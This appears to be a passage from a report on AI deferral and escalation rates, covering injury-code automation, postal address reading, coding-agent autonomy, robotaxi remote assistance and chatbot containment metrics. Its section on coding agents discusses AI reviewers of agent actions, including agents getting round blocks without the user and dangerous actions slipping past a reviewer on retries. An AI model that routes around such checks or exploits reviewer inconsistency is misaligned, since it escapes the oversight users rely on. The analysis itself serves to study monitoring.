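Removing easy cases changes the work that people do, even if the total accuracy of the system improves.

The condition being screened for is usually more common among the cases an AI leaves to people than among all cases. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women, eight of whom have cancer, and an AI correctly clears 600 who don't. The share with cancer rises from 0.8% of all the women to 2% of the remaining 400. If a radiologist still recalled 2% of the women they read, they would recall only eight instead of 20, and could find every cancer only if they raised no false alarms. To recall 20 women, they would have to recall 5% of the remaining 400.

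The Serengeti photographs show a similar change. Animals appear in about 30% of all photographs but in 46% of those the AI deferred. A system that also removes the obvious positives may leave the proportion unchanged or reduce it. In the fact-checking experiment, 65% of all statements were true, compared with 57% of those left for people under the rule that hid the AI's probability. The researchers told participants the new proportion. Any deferral system could do the same, so that people do not expect the deferred cases to have the old proportion.

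The cases left to people also tend to be harder. Without AI assistance, the fact-checkers were right on 68.9% of all statements but only about 64% of those the AI was unsure about. A manager who compared a reviewer's accuracy before and after deferral began could mistake this difference for a decline in skill. The people who labelled the Serengeti archive agreed with the consensus on about 97% of photographs, while the participants in the experiment were right on about 60% of the deferred ones. That comparison exaggerates the effect of difficulty, because the participants had less practice and the researchers had picked half the photographs from the AI's mistakes.

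The Serengeti study also shows that a drop in the number of cases people check can overstate the time saved. Bondi and colleagues estimate that people would need about 3 hours a month to check the deferred photographs and 302 hours to check all 109,000. The second figure assumes ten seconds per photograph, but the paper estimates that an easy one takes only one second. If the easy photographs took one second each, checking everything would take about 33 hours. Deferral would then save about 90% of the time, rather than the 99% suggested by the drop in photographs.

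In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, automating about 55% of the statements reduced the time people spent by 55%. Participants worked about 40% faster when the AI rated a statement as certainly true than when it gave even odds, partly because they made less effort after seeing a confident answer. Time savings therefore need to be measured for each task.

People also lose practice on routine cases when an AI handles them. A radiologist may learn to recognise an unusual scan partly by seeing many ordinary ones, and may need that experience if the AI fails. The experiments offer only indirect evidence about this loss of practice. In the first stage of the fact-checking study, participants became faster and possibly more accurate after about 25 statements, and radiologists became faster as they got used to the experiment's software. These results show that practice helps with a new task,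 but not whether a professional's skill fades over years without it, because the Serengeti task took under half an hour and the median fact-checker finished in 44 minutes.

In MASAI, detection rose while radiologists did 44% fewer readings, which is some reassurance about the effect of a lower volume of work. But the radiologists had the AI's marks to help them, so the result does not show how well they would have read without them. Measuring lost skill would require testing the same people without AI before the system is introduced and again after they have used it for some time.

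An organisation can preserve some of its reviewers' practice by mixing routine cases with known answers into the queue. It can also use these cases to compare reviewers' accuracy over time at a constant level of difficulty. At $5 a review, adding one routine case for every nine deferred ones costs about 56 cents per deferred case and takes time that reviewers could have spent on cases where they help more.

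## Public records of the human share over time

Experiments rarely last long enough to show how the division of work between people and an AI shifts as the software, the cases and the staff change. Two US agencies have left longer records. For every survey year from 2014 to 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has published the share of its injury codes that a computer assigns. Since the late 1990s, the Postal Service has been closing the centers where people read difficult addresses. The human share fell a long way at both agencies, though it also rose sharply twice at the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

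### Four ways to halve an escalation rate

Suppose a calibrated system handles 1,000 cases, 600 of them at 97% confidence, 200 at 88% and 200 at 70%. With the threshold at 90%, it keeps the first 600, gets 18 of those wrong and sends the other 400 to people. Four quite different changes would each bring the escalation rate down from 40% to 20%:

| Change | Cases counted | Sent to people | Escalation rate | Errors among automated cases |
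|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 18 of 600 (3%) |
| Better model | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| Lower threshold | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 42 of 800 (5.25%) |
| Easier cases | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| Changed count | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 18 of 1,600 (1.1%) |

The better model gives 97% confidence to the cases that used to get 88%, and is right on 97% of them. If the threshold is lowered to 85% instead, the old model handles those same cases at its old accuracy, which adds 24 errors. In the "easier cases" row, the model and threshold stay the same, but routine cases replace half of each doubtful group. In the last row, a manager starts counting 1,000 blank forms that the system had always filed correctly, and people still receive the same 400 cases.

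Measuring the error rate among automated cases, which requires random checks as explained earlier, would reveal the lower threshold. It would not distinguish the better model from the easier cases, because the rate is 3% in both. To tell those two apart, an organisation can run the old and new versions of the system on the same set of old cases. The better model would escalate 20% of the original 1,000, while the old one would still escalate 40%. The changed count is easiest to spot in the raw number of cases that reach people, which a percentage hides.

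### A thousand injuries coded again

The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects more than 200,000 short descriptions of work-related injuries and illnesses each year through its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII). To turn them into statistics, the bureau gives each description six codes. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) gives the example of a nurse who strained their lower back while catching a patient who had slipped. The codes record the occupation (nurse), the nature of the injury (a strain), the part of the body (the lower back), the event (overexertion in catching), the source (the patient) and any secondary source.

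Staff used to assign all of these by hand. Alexander Measure, who led some of the automation work, joined the bureau as an economist and picked up machine learning from online courses, according to Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019).

To compare the computer with its staff, the bureau needed correct answers that did not simply repeat what the staff had written. It took 1,000 random cases from the 2011 survey, hid their original codes and sent each case to three experts in different regions, who coded it from scratch without discussing it. Experts in the national office then settled the disagreements, of which there were many, because any two regional experts agreed only 70.4% of the time on average. Measure used the settled codes as a gold standard and scored three sets of answers against it:

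| Code | Manual process in 2011 | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | Not available | 85.0% |

The logistic regression model, which the bureau was using at the time, mainly weighs which words and word pairs appear in a description. The neural network also uses word order and handles misspellings better. Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, illustrates the problem of word order with a man who fell on a car and a car that fell on a man, and the problem of misspelling with a job title written as "lansaper".

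The manual figures look poor for a process that already included automatic consistency checks and state and national reviews, but many of the wrong codes were close to the right ones. Counting only the first two digits of each code, the manual process was right on 82% of events and the neural network on 87%. The logistic regression model, which beat the staff on full codes, did slightly worse than they did on the first two digits for events and sources. The case for automation therefore depended partly on how much detail the statistics needed.

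The bureau had humans code some cases even though the computer was more accurate on average. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how to choose the confidence threshold for accepting the computer's codes. The method tests each candidate threshold by using the computer's code when its confidence is above the threshold and the human's code otherwise, then comparing the mixture with the gold standard. The best threshold produces the most accurate mixture.

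This accounts for human error without a separate model of the staff. At the best threshold, the computer and the staff are about equally accurate on cases at the cut-off, so the threshold can be surprisingly low. If staff were right on 52% of event codes whatever the computer's confidence, the best threshold for events would be about 52%. A threshold of 90% would send staff many codes that the computer would get right more often. Like any replay, though, the procedure assumes that staff would code the doubtful cases as they did when they coded everything.

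### A slow start

The bureau first used the autocoder in 2012 to review codes that people had assigned, according to the Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025). It began using the autocoder to assign some occupation codes in 2014, then added codes for the nature of the injury and the part of the body in 2015, events and sources in 2016, and secondary sources in 2019.

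Measure recommends moving slowly in case something unexpected happens. It also recommends keeping people involved, holding back a sample of cases, and continually reassessing the system.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives the share for each code. The last column here is the simple average of the six:

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Event | Source | Secondary source | Average |
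|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2015 | 60% | 42% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 14% | 25% | 0% | 42% |
| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 46% | 46% | 0% | 51% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 59% | 74% | 0% | 68% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 73% | 71% | 91% | 85% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 50% | 73% | 66% |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 92% |
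| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 81% | 84% | 79% | 81% |

(Measure's 2017 paper has the 2015 figures for nature and part the other way round.)

The bureau used the same type of model until 2017 and could have had it code every case in 2014. Much of the early fall in the human share therefore came from the bureau's decision to let the computer do more, which is closer to lowering a threshold than to improving a model. In this case, the decision probably also improved the codes, because the computer was replacing a less accurate process.

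The big jump in 2018 came when neural networks replaced logistic regression for that year's survey, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement Part B* (2021) confirms. The automatic share of nature codes rose by 24 percentage points, from 70% to 94%, although the new model was only 2.8 points more accurate in the gold-standard test. A small gain in accuracy can have that effect if many cases had scores just below the threshold. The neural network may also have given higher confidence scores in general, or the bureau may have reset the threshold. The yearly shares alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

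In 2019 the average rose from 68% to 85%, mostly because the computer started coding secondary sources, which had counted as 0% the year before. The average across the other five codes rose only from 81% to 84%. Secondary sources also seem easy to add, since most cases don't have one and the right answer is often "none".

The 85% figure has had two meanings. Measure told Nextgov in May 2019 that the computer was assigning roughly 85% of the primary codes, which matches the average of his estimates for five codes in the 2018 survey. The bureau's official figure of 85% for 2019 covers six codes.

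### What the computer's share leaves out

These are shares of codes, and each injury has six. In 2022 people assigned 8% of all codes but 17% of the occupation codes, so at least 17% of injuries needed a person. That figure would have been 48% if every code left to people had belonged to a different injury. The human share for 2022 was therefore 8% of codes, but somewhere between 17% and 48% of injuries.

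People also check the codes that the computer assigns. The Department of Labor notes that staff validated the automatic codes in 2022, and *NLP in Practice* (Boon, Tomson and colleagues, 2024) describes human review of all the computer's predictions. The computer therefore proposes 92% of the codes, but staff can still correct them, so it works less independently than 92% coverage would normally imply. Nextgov reports that staff used the time they saved to contact companies that had not responded and to review the coded results.

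### Why the human share rose in 2023

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* attributes the second reversal, a drop in automatic coding, to the bureau's move to a new version of its injury classification in 2023. The bureau had expected a temporary decline because the switch reduced the training data and added noise. In 2017, Measure had warned that a new classification might force a return to manual coding until staff had labelled enough cases.

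The yearly figures support this explanation. The share of occupation codes assigned automatically rose from 83% to 89% in 2023, while the shares for the five injury codes fell by 8 to 23 percentage points. Occupation codes belong to a separate classification, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics had last changed in 2019, according to its *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC*. If the model had got worse, or the bureau had become more cautious about all codes, the share for occupation codes should have fallen too.

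The recovery has been gradual. Partway through the 2024 survey, after the Bureau of Labor Statistics had added the 2023 labels to the training data, the computer was assigning 84% of codes. In an earlier filing, the bureau reported 83% partway through the 2023 survey, which ended at 81%, so the final 2024 figure may also be slightly lower.

### The unexplained fall in 2020

The evidence for 2020 is weaker. The bureau's later filings give the overall share for 2019, 2021 and 2022 but leave out 2020, when the share fell to about 66%. The nearest thing to an official explanation is the label "COVID-19" on Boon and colleagues' chart of the yearly shares.

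The pandemic changed the mix of cases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How COVID-19 is reflected in the SOII data* estimates that private employers had 1,176,340 cases in 2020 that led to time off work. Of these, 390,020, or 33%, fell into a leftover category for viral diseases without their own code. The last figure the bureau had published for that category was 20 cases, in 2015. A model trained on past labels would have had almost no examples of the category to learn from.

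A rough calculation can test whether the shift was large enough. Suppose people had coded every one of these viral cases and the computer had kept its 2019 share of all the others:

| Code | Actual share in 2019 | Calculated share in 2020 | Actual share in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 90% | 60% | 65% |
| Nature | 94% | 63% | 73% |
| Part | 91% | 61% | 70% |
| Event | 73% | 49% | 66% |
| Source | 71% | 47% | 50% |
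| Secondary source | 91% | 61% | 73% |

The actual shares fell less than the calculated ones for every code, so the viral cases could account for the whole drop even if the computer coded some of them. (The match is only approximate, because the 33% is an estimate for all private employers and the automatic shares describe the cases the survey collected.)

But the pandemic does not obviously explain why the computer's share fell most for occupation codes, by 25 points. A new disease should not make it harder to recognise a registered nurse from a job title. The bureau may have sent whole COVID-19 cases to its staff, including the codes the computer could have assigned, but no document confirms this. The new occupation classification does not convincingly explain the drop on its own, because the computer assigned 90% of occupation codes in 2019, the classification's first year.

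A change of model might have contributed to the fall. The bureau's filings date its switch to a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to the 2020 survey, but Boon and colleagues and Oh both date it to 2021. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* acknowledges that the pandemic also made data collection staff harder to reach in the 2019 and 2020 surveys. A shortage of staff, however, would be a reason to automate more codes. The pandemic was probably the main cause of the fall, but how it affected each code remains unclear.

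By 2021 the computer was again assigning 95% of nature codes, even though COVID-19 cases kept arriving. The bureau retrains the model every year, so the model now had many labelled examples of these cases. The pattern was also simple to learn because the bureau put them under the same few codes. The cases had been unfamiliar to the model in 2020 but not especially difficult. Retraining may not fully explain the change. The bureau may also have introduced the transformer that year, and it had begun to collect details from all employers on injuries that led only to restricted work or a job transfer.

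Both reversals gave people a lot more work. With 200,000 descriptions and six codes each, a drop in the automated share from 85% to 66% raises the number of codes staff must assign from about 180,000 to 400,000. An agency that had cut its coding staff to match the 2019 figures would have needed more than twice as many coders a year later.

### Fifty-five encoding centers become one

The Postal Service had 55 remote encoding centers in the late 1990s and 15 by 2005. Since 2014 it has had one, in Salt Lake City. By its own account, the share of addresses its machines could not read fell from more than half to about 1% over roughly the same period.

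The number of centers is a crude measure of the work, because centers differ in size and keyers got faster once the reader began to supply part of the address. The read rate, as mentioned earlier, ignores errors.

Better recognition and the decline in handwritten mail both reduced the keyers' work, but they cannot have contributed equally to the rise in the read rate. Recognition must have improved a great deal, because a switch to printed addresses is unlikely to explain the whole change. If the machines had never improved, they would already have had to read about 99% of printed addresses in the 1990s, and nearly all the mail they failed to read, more than half of the total, would have had to be handwritten. That is hard to believe, because businesses sent most of the letters.

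An invented example shows how the two causes interact. Suppose that out of 1,000 letters in the 1990s, 200 had handwritten addresses, and the machines read 10% of those and 55% of the printed ones. Today 50 are handwritten, and the machines read 90% of those and 99.5% of the rest:

| | Letters left to keyers, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Old machines, old mail | 540 |
| Old machines, today's mail | 473 |
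| Today's machines, old mail | 24 |
| Today's machines, today's mail | 10 |

The decline in handwriting cuts the keyers' work by more than half with today's machines, from 24 letters to 10, but would have cut it by only an eighth with the old ones. So there is no single answer to how much of the fall each cause explains. In this example the machines account for most of the fall, but the decline in handwriting could still determine whether a second encoding center is worth keeping open.

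The amount of keying also depends on the total volume of mail. One percent of 100 million letters is a million images, which would take about 1,100 hours to key at 900 images an hour. If the volume halves and the escalation rate stays at 1%, the keying time halves too.

The addresses that remain are harder than the ones keyers used to see. When machines failed on more than half of all mail, the keyers' queue must have included many ordinary letters. Suppose even a keyer cannot resolve 0.5% of all addresses. Those addresses would make up at most 1% of a queue that holds half the mail, but could make up half of a queue that holds 1% of it. The illegible lines and covered addresses that reach Salt Lake City are consistent with this change. Each further gain in the read rate is therefore likely to be harder than the last.

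### How far these records generalise

Reading addresses and coding injuries are unusually good tasks for this kind of system. Both change slowly. The bureau used one version of its injury classification from 2011 to 2022, and a street address can stay the same even longer. People can also check the answers against a database of addresses or the judgement of several experts. Staff at each agency had done the work by hand for years, which left a large supply of labels. Measure's neural network learned from about 1.2 million coded cases.

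The bureau's two reversals came when some of these conditions failed. In 2020 a third of the cases were of a type the model had rarely seen, and in 2023 many of the old labels no longer matched the classification. A company whose products and policies change every few months could face a smaller version of the 2023 problem several times a year, without a million past cases to retrain on.

Similar tasks do seem to benefit. Boon and colleagues describe another of the bureau's systems, which sorts purchases in household spending diaries into categories. It matches about half of the entries directly against a dictionary and uses machine learning for others, flagging the doubtful ones for people. The bureau estimated that the system would cut processing time by 73% and be as accurate as manual coding, which had an error rate of 11.8%.

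However, only systems that survive leave records this long. The Department of Labor's inventory lists five uses of AI as retired. One was a tool that suggested occupation codes from descriptions of job duties, a task very close to one the injury autocoder still performs. The inventory gives no reasons, so these tools may have failed or been replaced by better ones. The injury-coding and mail systems are successes, and the typical system probably has a less impressive history.

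## What companies report about escalation

Companies decide what to count and when to publish it. Makers of coding agents report how often people step in, but rarely how often work no one checked is wrong. Robotaxi companies report their crashes but keep secret how often their cars get human help.

### Coding agents

A coding agent edits files, runs commands and tests its own work on a user's computer. It defers when it asks the user a question or requests approval for an action. The user can also interrupt the agent without being asked. This is not deferral, although companies often report the two together.

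Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's own agent, Claude Code. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, give figures for the agents in Cursor, a code editor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures the agents that the company's researchers use, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports its main results. The three companies count different things:

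| Whose work | What the company counts | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Sessions in which every action runs without approval | About 20% for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions |
| Claude Code users | Turns that the user interrupts | 5% after about 10 sessions, around 9% for experienced users |
| Anthropic's staff | Human interventions per session | 5.4 in August 2025, 3.3 in December |
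| Cursor users | Chats with at least one interruption for the user | About 7% |
| OpenAI's researchers | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents complete unaided | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October |
| OpenAI's researchers | Four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents complete unaided | 13% in March 2026, 35% in October |

(A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need.)

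In the first two rows, experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt more often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it runs and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This change of habit can remove most human checks even if the model stays the same. A typical session has about four turns of around ten actions each, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). A user who approved every action would make about 40 decisions per session. One who approves everything automatically and interrupts 9% of turns would step in about once every three sessions. The real difference is smaller because Claude Code requires approval to change files or run commands, but not to read files.

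### Changed habits or better models

The rise in automatic approval is a difference between newer and more experienced users, not a trend over time. Some people probably do come to trust the agent, but cautious users may also quit before their 750th session, leaving those who preferred automatic approval all along. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day and is unlikely to be a typical user. Claude Code also requires manual approval by default, so some of the rise may come from people discovering the setting that turns it off.

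Anthropic's main evidence that better models are not the whole explanation is that the longest turns grew steadily. Between October 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. A sudden improvement in the model should have produced a jump at each release instead. This is suggestive, but the curve would also be smooth if users switched to new models gradually. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, which shows how easily a change in who uses a product can affect this measure.

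The later Anthropic study separates the two causes better. It covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and a classifier rated each user's knowledge of the task on a five-point scale. A novice's message led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. Among sessions with the same family of models, in the same month and on similar work, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions. That adds up to about 41% from the bottom of the scale to the top, much less than the raw difference. People who know more about a task therefore seem to get more independent work out of the same model.

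Sessions with more expert users also succeed more often. With similar controls, novices had verifiable success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. However, the ratings are not fully independent of the results. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice.

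The fall in interventions among Anthropic's staff is better evidence of improvement, because the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months. If staff had just stopped paying attention, success should not have risen. But the staff also gained experience, and the product changed along with the model. Interventions are also averaged over all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks. Interventions per session could also have fallen because sessions got shorter. Giving the same staff a set of old tasks, with the old and new models assigned at random, would show how much the model contributed.

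In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Anthropic found that Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 12% of stops were to ask for missing passwords or access, and 11% were to ask for approval, both of which a more capable model would still need. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and agents in the benchmarks described earlier often asked needless questions.

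Claude did much of the counting in these studies by reading transcripts. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions taken through its API, but its checks found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits.

### When another model does the approving

In Cursor, many actions run without review because they are on an approved list or take place in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. A small model reviews the others and blocks about 4% of them. It explains the block to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue without involving the user.

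Gomes and McPeak contrast the 4% block rate with the roughly 40% of actions previously blocked for business customers, but the 4% covers only actions that reach the reviewer. It also doesn't show how often the agent resolves a block without the user, because that depends on how many actions are reviewed per chat. With two reviewed actions per chat, about 8% of chats would contain a block, close to the 7% in which the user is interrupted. With 20, 56% would contain one, and the agent would have to resolve most of the blocks alone.

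A low interruption rate is good only if the reviewer still stops dangerous actions. Gomes and McPeak tested their reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from their own developers' work and on invented dangerous cases, but they give no error rate. They also looked for actions that it allowed on some runs and blocked on others. A dangerous action allowed 60% of the time would get through 84% of the time if the agent tried twice, assuming independent decisions.

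Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an error rate for a similar reviewer, which let through nine (17%) of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The article also reports that users accept 93% of the approval requests they see.

### Research tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI's unaided completion rate counts a task only if the agent succeeds and nobody intervenes. In October 2026, 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks did not meet both conditions. These included failures as well as successes with human help, so 54% is not an escalation rate.

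OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and the analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often on tasks that are hard to judge, the published success rates are too high.

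Success rates also depend on the kind of task. EconoTimes reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If an agent had only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of them, its overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement at either. The September report shows a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August. Some of the rise in unaided completion could therefore come from a change in the mix of tasks, although success also improved within several levels of difficulty.

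OpenAI has a less direct measure of how often its researchers ask people for help. Posts to one of its main internal technical support channels fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours because attendance had dropped. The company knows of no other staffed channel that took over the questions. It attributes the decline to coding agents, which it says are good at this kind of troubleshooting, but its report doesn't include how often the agents' answers were wrong.

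### Robotaxis and their remote assistants

A robotaxi that meets an unusual road closure can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a route, and the car usually keeps control of the steering and brakes. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how many such sessions they had per mile or per trip, and how often a human answer changed the car's plan. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, says that all seven declined to provide this information.

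The companies gave different reasons for not publishing how often remote operators assist their vehicles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says only that the frequency "varies" at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. May Mobility argues that the industry has no standard way to count sessions, so publishing the numbers could mislead people. Waymo considers the numbers trade secrets. Tesla left the question out of its reply, although its operators can drive a car directly at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

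Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. The fleet drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week.

These figures set only a loose upper limit on how often people help. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride. If an answer takes ten seconds, they could give about ten answers per ride, or roughly one per mile, but they could also spend most of their time waiting.

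In its reply to Markey, Waymo says that better software has materially reduced requests per mile, but it gives no numbers. Waymo also says that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how much people help. For example, if cars send 100 requests and resolve 80 of them themselves, people answer 20. New software that eliminates half of those 80 would cut requests by 40%, but people would still answer 20.

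Motional, another of the seven, disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its cars' remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These percentages alone don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. If every other kind of request had stayed at its old level, the total would have fallen by almost 90%, but the same percentages would also appear if the total had not changed and other problems had replaced the obstacles.

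The most specific figures are from 2023 and concern Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time. Gizmodo quotes Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, as saying that people assisted the cars 2–4% of the time in complex cities. The company later said that an assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles.

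These numbers are consistent with each other. An assistant is busy 30% of the time with 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time, and 80% of the time with 20 cars that each need help 4% of the time. Vogt also said that the rate was already so low that reducing it much further would save little money. A company can therefore stop trying to lower its escalation rate well before its cars can handle every case on their own.

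Waymo has far more vehicles per assistant (43) than Cruise, but this doesn't prove that its cars need less help. If all 3,000 Waymo cars were on the road and each assistant handled one car at a time, assistants could be helping each car up to 2.3% of the time on average. If half the cars were parked or charging, the limit for the rest would be 4.7%, which is above Cruise's 2–4%.

### The school bus in Austin

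*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how an empty Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children on the other side of the road from the car, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally, and nobody crashed.

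Waymo cars had made similar mistakes before. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that a software fault had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. Waymo updated the software in November and said it believed the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. In the January incident, a person had given the wrong answer, though from the street it would have looked like the earlier software fault.

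In deferral terms, the car sent an uncertain case to a human expert, as a rejector should, but the expert was wrong. The incident would look normal in a count of escalations and would not appear in a count of errors among cases the car decided alone. It would show up only in a check of the assistants' answers.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the incident casts doubt on this, and asks whether the assistant had a US driver's licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. It asks about the licence because Waymo uses assistants in the Philippines, who need only a local licence, but this assistant worked in Michigan. NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency has also opened an investigation into another illegal pass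 in Austin, on 25 March.

Robotaxi companies disclose more about outcomes than the makers of coding agents. They must report crashes to a federal regulator, and Waymo says that over their first 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. That figure covers the cars and their human assistants together, so it does not show how safe the cars would be without that help. It also leaves out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus.

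Waymo operated in six US cities in February 2026. By August it was in 15, where its cars kept meeting situations their software wasn't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). New cities could raise the number of requests for help per mile even while the software improved in the old ones, and a single national figure wouldn't show either change.

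### Why an abandoned chat can count as resolved

Customer-service companies often report containment, the share of conversations that end without reaching a person. Containment is close to coverage, but it also includes conversations in which the customer gave up. Some companies go further and call all these conversations resolved. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, has counted a resolution if the customer either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Counting only confirmed answers would miss many successes, because satisfied customers often close the window without replying, but annoyed customers may do that too.

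Suppose 1,000 people contact a company's chatbot. It solves 600 problems and passes 250 people to staff, and the other 150 give up. The company can report that the chatbot handled 75% of conversations, although it solved only 60% of the problems. If the company then hides the button for reaching a person and another 100 people give up instead of reaching staff, the escalation rate falls from 25% to 15% and the reported figure rises to 85%, even though the chatbot still solves 60% of the problems.

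Some of the people who gave up on the chatbot will telephone the next day. If the company counts calls separately, the chatbot's record won't show these failures, even as the call center gets busier. In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and its staff union publicly disputed whether a voice bot had reduced calls. The bank announced 45 job cuts after introducing the bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising and that managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted its assessment had been inadequate.

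The Swedish payments company Klarna also partly reversed course. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month. In 2025 its chief executive said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting customer-service staff again. A company can automate a large share of this work and still have problems serious enough to make it bring people back, although neither reversal shows that the AI's answers had become worse.

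Some industry analysts now want different measures. At a summit covered in *Contact center AI shifts focus to resolution* (Knight, 2026), Zeus Kerravala of ZK Research argued that companies should judge these systems by whether they met the customer's need across the whole journey. Companies would have to follow a customer from the chatbot to the telephone and check whether the same problem came back.

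### What EU law requires of platforms

Social media platforms have less freedom to choose which measures they report in the European Union. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report on their moderation twice a year. The reports must cover the use of automated tools and include indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. No comparable rule requires robotaxi companies to publish how often people help their cars.

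An error rate depends heavily on how a platform calculates it. Suppose software removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 4,000 of the removals and the platform restores 1,000 posts. The error rate is 1% if the platform divides the restored posts by all removals, but 25% if it divides them by the appeals. The first calculation counts every removal without an appeal as correct, even though some users don't bother to appeal. The second covers only disputed removals, which are more likely to be mistakes. Changing the appeal form could change either figure even if the software stayed the same.

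Appeals against removals also don't measure how many harmful posts the software left up. To estimate that number, people have to check a random sample of the posts that stayed online.

### What a company would have to publish

For an escalation rate to be informative, a company would need to publish several other figures with it:

- **The number of cases and the number that reached a person.** The definition of a case has to stay the same from one report to the next. A robotaxi company could use miles driven without a passenger and with one, and a chatbot company could use customers with a problem instead of conversations.
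- **What happened to each request for help.** Waymo, for example, would separate requests that the car resolved itself from those that a person answered, and say how many answers changed the car's plan.
- **Cases that ended with no decision.** These include abandoned chats and unfinished tasks, along with customers who came back within, say, a week.
- **The error rate among automated cases.** It should come from a random sample, and the company should state the sample's size and who judged the answers.
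- **The error rate among human answers.** The school-bus incident would appear here.
- **Changes to the rules.** These include new confidence thresholds, default settings and approved lists.
- **Results on a fixed set of old cases.** The company should run each new version of the system on the same ones.
- **Hours of human work.** The escalation rate alone can overstate the time saved.

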